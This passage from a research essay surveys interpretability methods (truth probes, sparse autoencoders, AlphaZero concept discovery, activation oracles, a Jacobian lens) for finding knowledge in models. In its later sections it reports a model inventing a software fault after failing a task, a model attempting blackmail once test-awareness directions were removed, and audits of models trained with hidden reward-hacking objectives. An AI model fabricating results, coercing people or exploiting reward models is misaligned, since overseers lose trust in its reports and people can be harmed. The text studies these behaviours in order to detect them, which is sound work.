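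The closest method is PINOSE, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*. People wrote a few example questions, and Llama 2 7B used them to generate many more. The model answered each question several times and then checked which of its answers agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues labelled answers "true" if they agreed with most of the others and "false" if they disagreed with most, then trained a small probe on 20,000 of these labelled examples.

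They tested the probe on questions from three existing datasets and measured how often it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. They compared it with a probe trained on human-labelled statements.

| Test set | PINOSE | Probe with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.4% | 69.7% |
| TriviaQA | 83.9% | 69.3% |
| WebQuestions | 83.3% | 75.6% |
| Plain statements | 86.6% | 90.2% |

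The probe trained on human labels did better than PINOSE only on plain statements, the format of its own training data. PINOSE's advantage on the other three sets therefore comes at least partly from training on questions and answers. Variety also seems to help, since on each of the three question sets, training on enough generated questions, between about 3,000 and 10,000, gave better results than training on 1,000 questions from the dataset itself.

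This is good evidence that a model can write the training questions for a truth probe. But PINOSE doesn't use contrast pairs, and its labels come from the model's output, so a misconception counts as true if the model repeats it consistently. Zhang and colleagues used the generated questions only for training. They didn't look through them for surprising answers, and people had chosen all the test questions.

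Researchers could test the whole loop on a model with a planted fact, much as AuditBench uses planted behaviours. They would train one copy of a model on documents that state an invented fact about a chemical, and leave another copy unchanged. A generator given only the chemical's name would then write claims about it, and CCS would score them on both copies. The researchers could count how often the generator produced the planted fact, and how often the probe ranked it highly on the first copy but not on the second. Separate counts would show whether a search failed because of the generator or the probe.

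## Searching activations without a question

Truth probes, generated questions and audits by conversation all begin with words that a person or a model has written. Researchers also have several methods for working out what a model's activations on ordinary text contain without first writing down a claim. Most of these methods return concepts, such as "ozone", so the engineer would still have to find out what the model holds true about ozone. People also still choose the text, name the concepts and decide which results are worth reading.

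### Rewriting activations as a few features

Each number in an activation usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers call these items features and hope each one matches a single concept a person would recognise.

In one standard version, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) set out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, training minimises

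$$L = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z$ holds the amount of each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the activation rebuilt from those amounts. The first term is the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second term penalizes the use of features by adding up the amounts and multiplying the sum by $\lambda$. There can be more features than the activation has dimensions, because a large collection of texts covers many concepts while a single sentence contains few.

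Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the list held three features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, there are several ways to describe the activation $(3, 4)$:

| Amounts used | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 of the first | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 of the first, 4 of the second | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
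| 5 of the third | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two descriptions are equally accurate, but the one with a single feature is cheaper. Training adjusts the directions as well as the amounts, so a pattern that keeps recurring in the activations tends to get a feature of its own. Nobody tells the network which patterns to look for. (Another common version drops the penalty and simply keeps the $K$ largest amounts.)

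The result is a long list of unnamed directions. To name one, a program collects texts in which the feature is strong and others in which it is weak, and a language model describes what the strong ones have in common. To check the description, a language model can mark whether the concept appears in further texts, and the program compares those marks with the feature's values. This procedure identified features for postal reform, for complaints that Congress is doing nothing, and for people named Katie or Kathryn in an autoencoder trained on speeches in the US Congress. Another autoencoder, trained on general text, had a feature for the Byzantine Empire that was active in English, French and Spanish.

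### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons that favored simpler methods. In the first, Kantamneni and co-authors tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used the autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the activations directly. In the second, by Wu and co-authors, four simpler methods detected 500 concepts more accurately than the autoencoder, and prompting was better at getting a model to mention a chosen concept. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

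Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. A rebuilt activation can't contain more information than the original, so a probe trained on the original has the advantage once people know what they want to detect. The autoencoder is useful when people don't yet know what to look for. Their leading example is a set of news headlines and the engagement each one received. Movva and co-authors trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses about what readers click on. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from the other methods they tried, and human raters found them more helpful.

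A second example comes closer to reading a model's plans. Lindsey and co-authors found that after a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the model then ended the next line with that word. They did not need to guess the word beforehand. They changed the activations and confirmed that this feature was part of how the model planned the rhyme.

This is a good account of why the results differ, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a modest sense. They mean a concept that a researcher can't specify in advance as the answer to their question, even if it is familiar once they see it. Everyone already had the concept of a rabbit, for example. In the headline study, the researchers had also decided to ask what makes people click, and they had engagement figures that served much the same purpose as labels do elsewhere. The autoencoder supplied candidate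 answers. The engineer has no comparable data for dangers that nobody has noticed.

Peng and colleagues make another point that does apply to her case. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can test the concept without the feature, so even a feature that makes a poor detector can suggest a good idea. For example, if the feature for protest headlines misses half of them, someone can still count all the protest headlines and check whether they attract more readers.

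### Bleach, ammonia and ozone

Peng and colleagues list a feature labeled "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia". The label describes the texts in which the feature is active. Mixing the two chemicals does release toxic gas, but a text that wrongly dismissed the danger might also activate the feature. The feature therefore marks a topic and doesn't show whether the model represents the warning as true.

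A concept is the sort of thing that a word or phrase can name, and it is neither true nor false. A claim takes a whole sentence. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for refrigerants and another for ozone. Both would probably be active in all of these texts:

- Freon-12 destroys ozone.
- Freon-12 has no effect on ozone.
- Chemists make Freon-12 from ozone.

More features would help tell the sentences apart, and the list from the Congress speeches includes one for phrases that stress negation or absence. But even a complete set would only show what each sentence asserts, which the engineer could see by reading it. To learn which of the three sentences the model represents as true, the list would need to include a feature for truth, and she would need to know which one it was.

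The engineer could learn more from features that are active without an obvious cause in the text. If model 1, which has worked out the ozone problem, is given "The repairman let the Freon-12 escape through the window", its ozone feature might be active although the sentence doesn't mention ozone. There would be no reason to expect this in model 2. The engineer still wouldn't know whether the gas destroyed ozone, produced it or merely resembled it, but she would have the topic she lacked. She could then write contrast pairs for each possibility and test them with a probe.

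### Concepts from a chess program

Research on AlphaZero is the closest test so far of whether people can extract knowledge that no one had thought to ask about. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already use. They found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the program's representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and her colleagues later looked for concepts that players don't already use.

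Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and her colleagues took the line of play that it preferred and compared it with a worse line from the same tree. If a concept motivates the better plan, they reasoned, it should be more strongly present in the activations along that line. They therefore searched for a vector $v$ that satisfies

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

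where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps most entries of the vector at zero. (As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the better line has to win by some margin.) They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

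These are contrast pairs, as in CCS, but AlphaZero's own search produces them. No person writes a question or says which line is better.

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and her colleagues filtered them in several stages:

1. They drew positions from games by AlphaZero in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that it had learned late in training.
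2. They looked for concepts that a weaker player could learn. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions for a concept. It trained on some examples of the concept and then faced others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in the activations for games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better fit. This removed a further 27.1%.

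Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the second stage and 17 or 18 the third.

As a control, the pupil also practiced on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the best moves provided. Practice on examples of one concept improved its play more, so those examples taught it something that ordinary exposure to strong play did not.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

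| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the numbers of concepts with gains and losses imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so the improvement probably isn't just chance.

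The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is less certain. The study had no control in which grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as it did for the pupil. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's moves may have taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and her colleagues acknowledge this possibility but add that players at this level search for unobvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that only four grandmasters took part.

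One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This made it possible to give up the queen later for long-term gain. Players know each of these ideas separately. The grandmaster described a similar plan from the same group of puzzles as useful but "not natural".

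Other evidence suggests that strong chess networks contain something beyond human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the grandmaster study, because the deeper layers might store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

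All of this is harder with a language model. The rules of chess define winning, so AlphaZero can compare two lines of play without human help, and the method gets its contrasts from that comparison. A model trained to predict text can rank two continuations by how likely they are, but from that ranking the engineer would learn what people tend to write about refrigerants. She would need some other measure of which continuation was better, and choosing it would be a way of asking a question. The chess study also relied on people for its standard of novelty, which was a large record of grandmaster games.

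### Models that answer questions about activations

A third group of methods turns activations into words. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes its output as

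$$O(y \mid q, H(x))$$

where $H(x)$ stands for the activations on a text $x$, $q$ is a question and $y$ is the answer. Training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The formula includes a question, $q$, so someone still has to write one. It can be as broad as "What is the model thinking about?", which requires no knowledge of ozone, and the oracle's answer is in sentences that may contain whole claims. But a broad question doesn't specify what to report, so the oracle's selection depends on the kinds of answers it was trained to give.

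It is also hard to tell where an answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the reconstruction alone. Suppose the engineer supplies the activations for a sentence about a refrigerator repair and asks whether the gas is harmful. The oracle could infer that the sentence was about Freon-12 and then answer from its own general knowledge. Since the oracle is a copy of the model under study, its knowledge might well match the model's, but in that case she could have asked the model directly.

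Karvonen and colleagues' tests include harder cases, in which the information is missing from the text and present only in the activations of a model that has had additional training. The oracles were not trained on activations from such models. Success in these cases is more persuasive, because an oracle couldn't get the answer by reconstructing the text. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is still hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training. An oracle may therefore never mention ozone even when the activations contain information about it.

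### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method for reading an activation without a question. The method, called the "Jacobian lens", produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens, they measure how a small change in an activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts sampled from text like the model's training data. For layer $\ell$ the average is a matrix

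$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and $t$ and $t'$ for positions in the text. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's ordinary output step gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

Averaging over prompts reduces the influence of any single unusual prompt. Suppose that moving an activation slightly in some direction raises the score of "fake" by 0.20 in one prompt and 0.10 in another, and lowers it by 0.03 in a third. The average effect is a rise of 0.09, so the direction counts as evidence for "fake" in general. If a direction raised the score by 0.20 in one prompt and had no effect in 999 others, its average effect would be almost zero.

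The words often describe assessments that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed words for its biological function. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a fault in some software, failed, and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model switched to inventing a fault, and "fake" before the model had written any word connected with deception.

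A single word can nearly express a claim if the context supplies the rest. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, matching the two steps of the calculation. The readers could fill in what was equal to seven because they knew the calculation. But if "ozone" appeared while the model read about a refrigerator, the engineer would have to guess the rest of the claim.

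An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears directly on whether a model's knowledge will appear without a question about it. They gave the model the same passage after one of two questions. The first asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the second asked for that word's part of speech. The model answered both correctly and used the grammatical property each time, but words such as "adjective" appeared in the lens during the passage only after the second question. Similarly, when the passage was a story, "past" appeared only after a question about its tense.

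Knowledge that a model uses without naming could therefore escape the lens. In these models, the part of an activation that the lens describes accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues show that this small part matters most for what the model can report. When they swapped one concept for another in it, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining part. But a search for knowledge that nobody has asked about must also cover information that the model isn't ready to report. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into one token, so detecting the name of an obscure chemical would probably require one of the lens's extensions.

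Anyone reading the lists must also choose what to look at. The researchers usually examined 25 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens would produce 25,000 ranked lists. In a test where the model found that it could blackmail an executive, they chose 28 words and word fragments, including "fictional" and "benchmark", that showed it suspected a set-up. When they removed the corresponding directions, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. These directions clearly affected what the model did, but the researchers already knew before reading the lists that models can recognise tests.

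### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic reported a harder test, in which the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. Its researchers had given a model a hidden objective. They first taught it about errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model then did other things that it had learned that reward models score highly, including some that its own training had never rewarded.

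Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three of them had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

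The successful teams may not have owed their success to the activations, because they also had the training data, some of which described the errors that the model exploited. Only one of the four teams lacked access, and if access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team. The audit shows that people with several tools can uncover a hidden objective, but not how much any one tool helped.

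The teams also knew that there was something to find, so they could treat a feature related to reward models as a lead and follow it until they could explain the model's behaviour. An autoencoder trained on general text will have features for deception, bias and crime in any model trained on novels and newspapers. An investigator with no reason to suspect this particular model might reasonably ignore them all.

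Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a similar model that anyone can use to test such methods. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a model trained to please biased reward models, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on ordinary prompts. In another model that tended to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick" during innocent conversations. However, the researchers already knew what each model had learned. The agents in AuditBench didn't have this knowledge, and tools that read activations helped them less than the best prompting tools.

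Even a clear word such as "bias" doesn't identify the model's objective. It could mean that the model avoids bias, is processing a biased news report or has the goal of exploiting a biased judge. The teams in the blind audit had to connect their clues with the model's behaviour or its training data before they could state its objective.

### The choice of text

A person who trains an autoencoder has to choose which texts to run the model on. The autoencoder learns only from the activations on those texts, so it would not reveal the difference between model 1 and model 2 if their activations matched on all of them.

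Training is less likely to find rare concepts, even when the collection includes them. If a feature is active in a share $f$ of the activations and lowers the loss by $g$ each time, it lowers the average loss by $f \times g$. With $g = 4$, a feature active once in 1,000 tokens lowers the average loss by 0.004, while one active once in 10 million lowers it by 0.0000004. When the list has room for only one of them, training favours the common one. A connection that nobody has noticed is probably rare, so training is likely to leave it out.

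The list of features also depends on the training run. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature missing from one list may appear in another, so training several autoencoders can help someone looking for an unknown concept, though it also gives them more lists to read.

Naming features can also make an unfamiliar concept look familiar. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds features in a model that relates images to text, then takes a name for each from a large vocabulary. This is efficient, but a concept with no word in the vocabulary gets the nearest one. Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching with examples, and say their concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Examples work for chess puzzles, where a player can try out a move, but the engineer couldn't easily learn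 about the upper atmosphere from unlabelled passages that activate the same feature.

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that choosing texts takes much less foresight than writing questions. The engineer could collect every chemistry book and scientific journal in a library, including articles on the atmosphere that she would never think to open. If the library covers 10,000 topics, a systematic set of questions about whether one topic affects another would have to cover almost 50 million pairs. The collection needs only a few passages on each topic, and she doesn't have to know which passage matters.

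This advantage depends on the model making the connection by itself as it reads. For model 1, "ozone" would have to become active during a passage about refrigerants, or "refrigerants" during a passage about the atmosphere. The experiment with the adjective suggests that a model can use a concept without its name becoming active. An autoencoder might still detect the concept, since it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, not only the part the model is ready to put into words.

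She would also need a rule for deciding which features to inspect. She could compare passages about Freon-12 with similar passages about ammonia, an older refrigerant, and list the features that are active only for Freon-12 and have no obvious source in the text. This rule doesn't mention the atmosphere, and it might reduce tens of thousands of features to a few dozen, whose labels she could read in an afternoon. "Ozone" might be one of those labels, along with manufacturers, patents and laboratory smells, but in 1930 she would have had little reason to investigate it.
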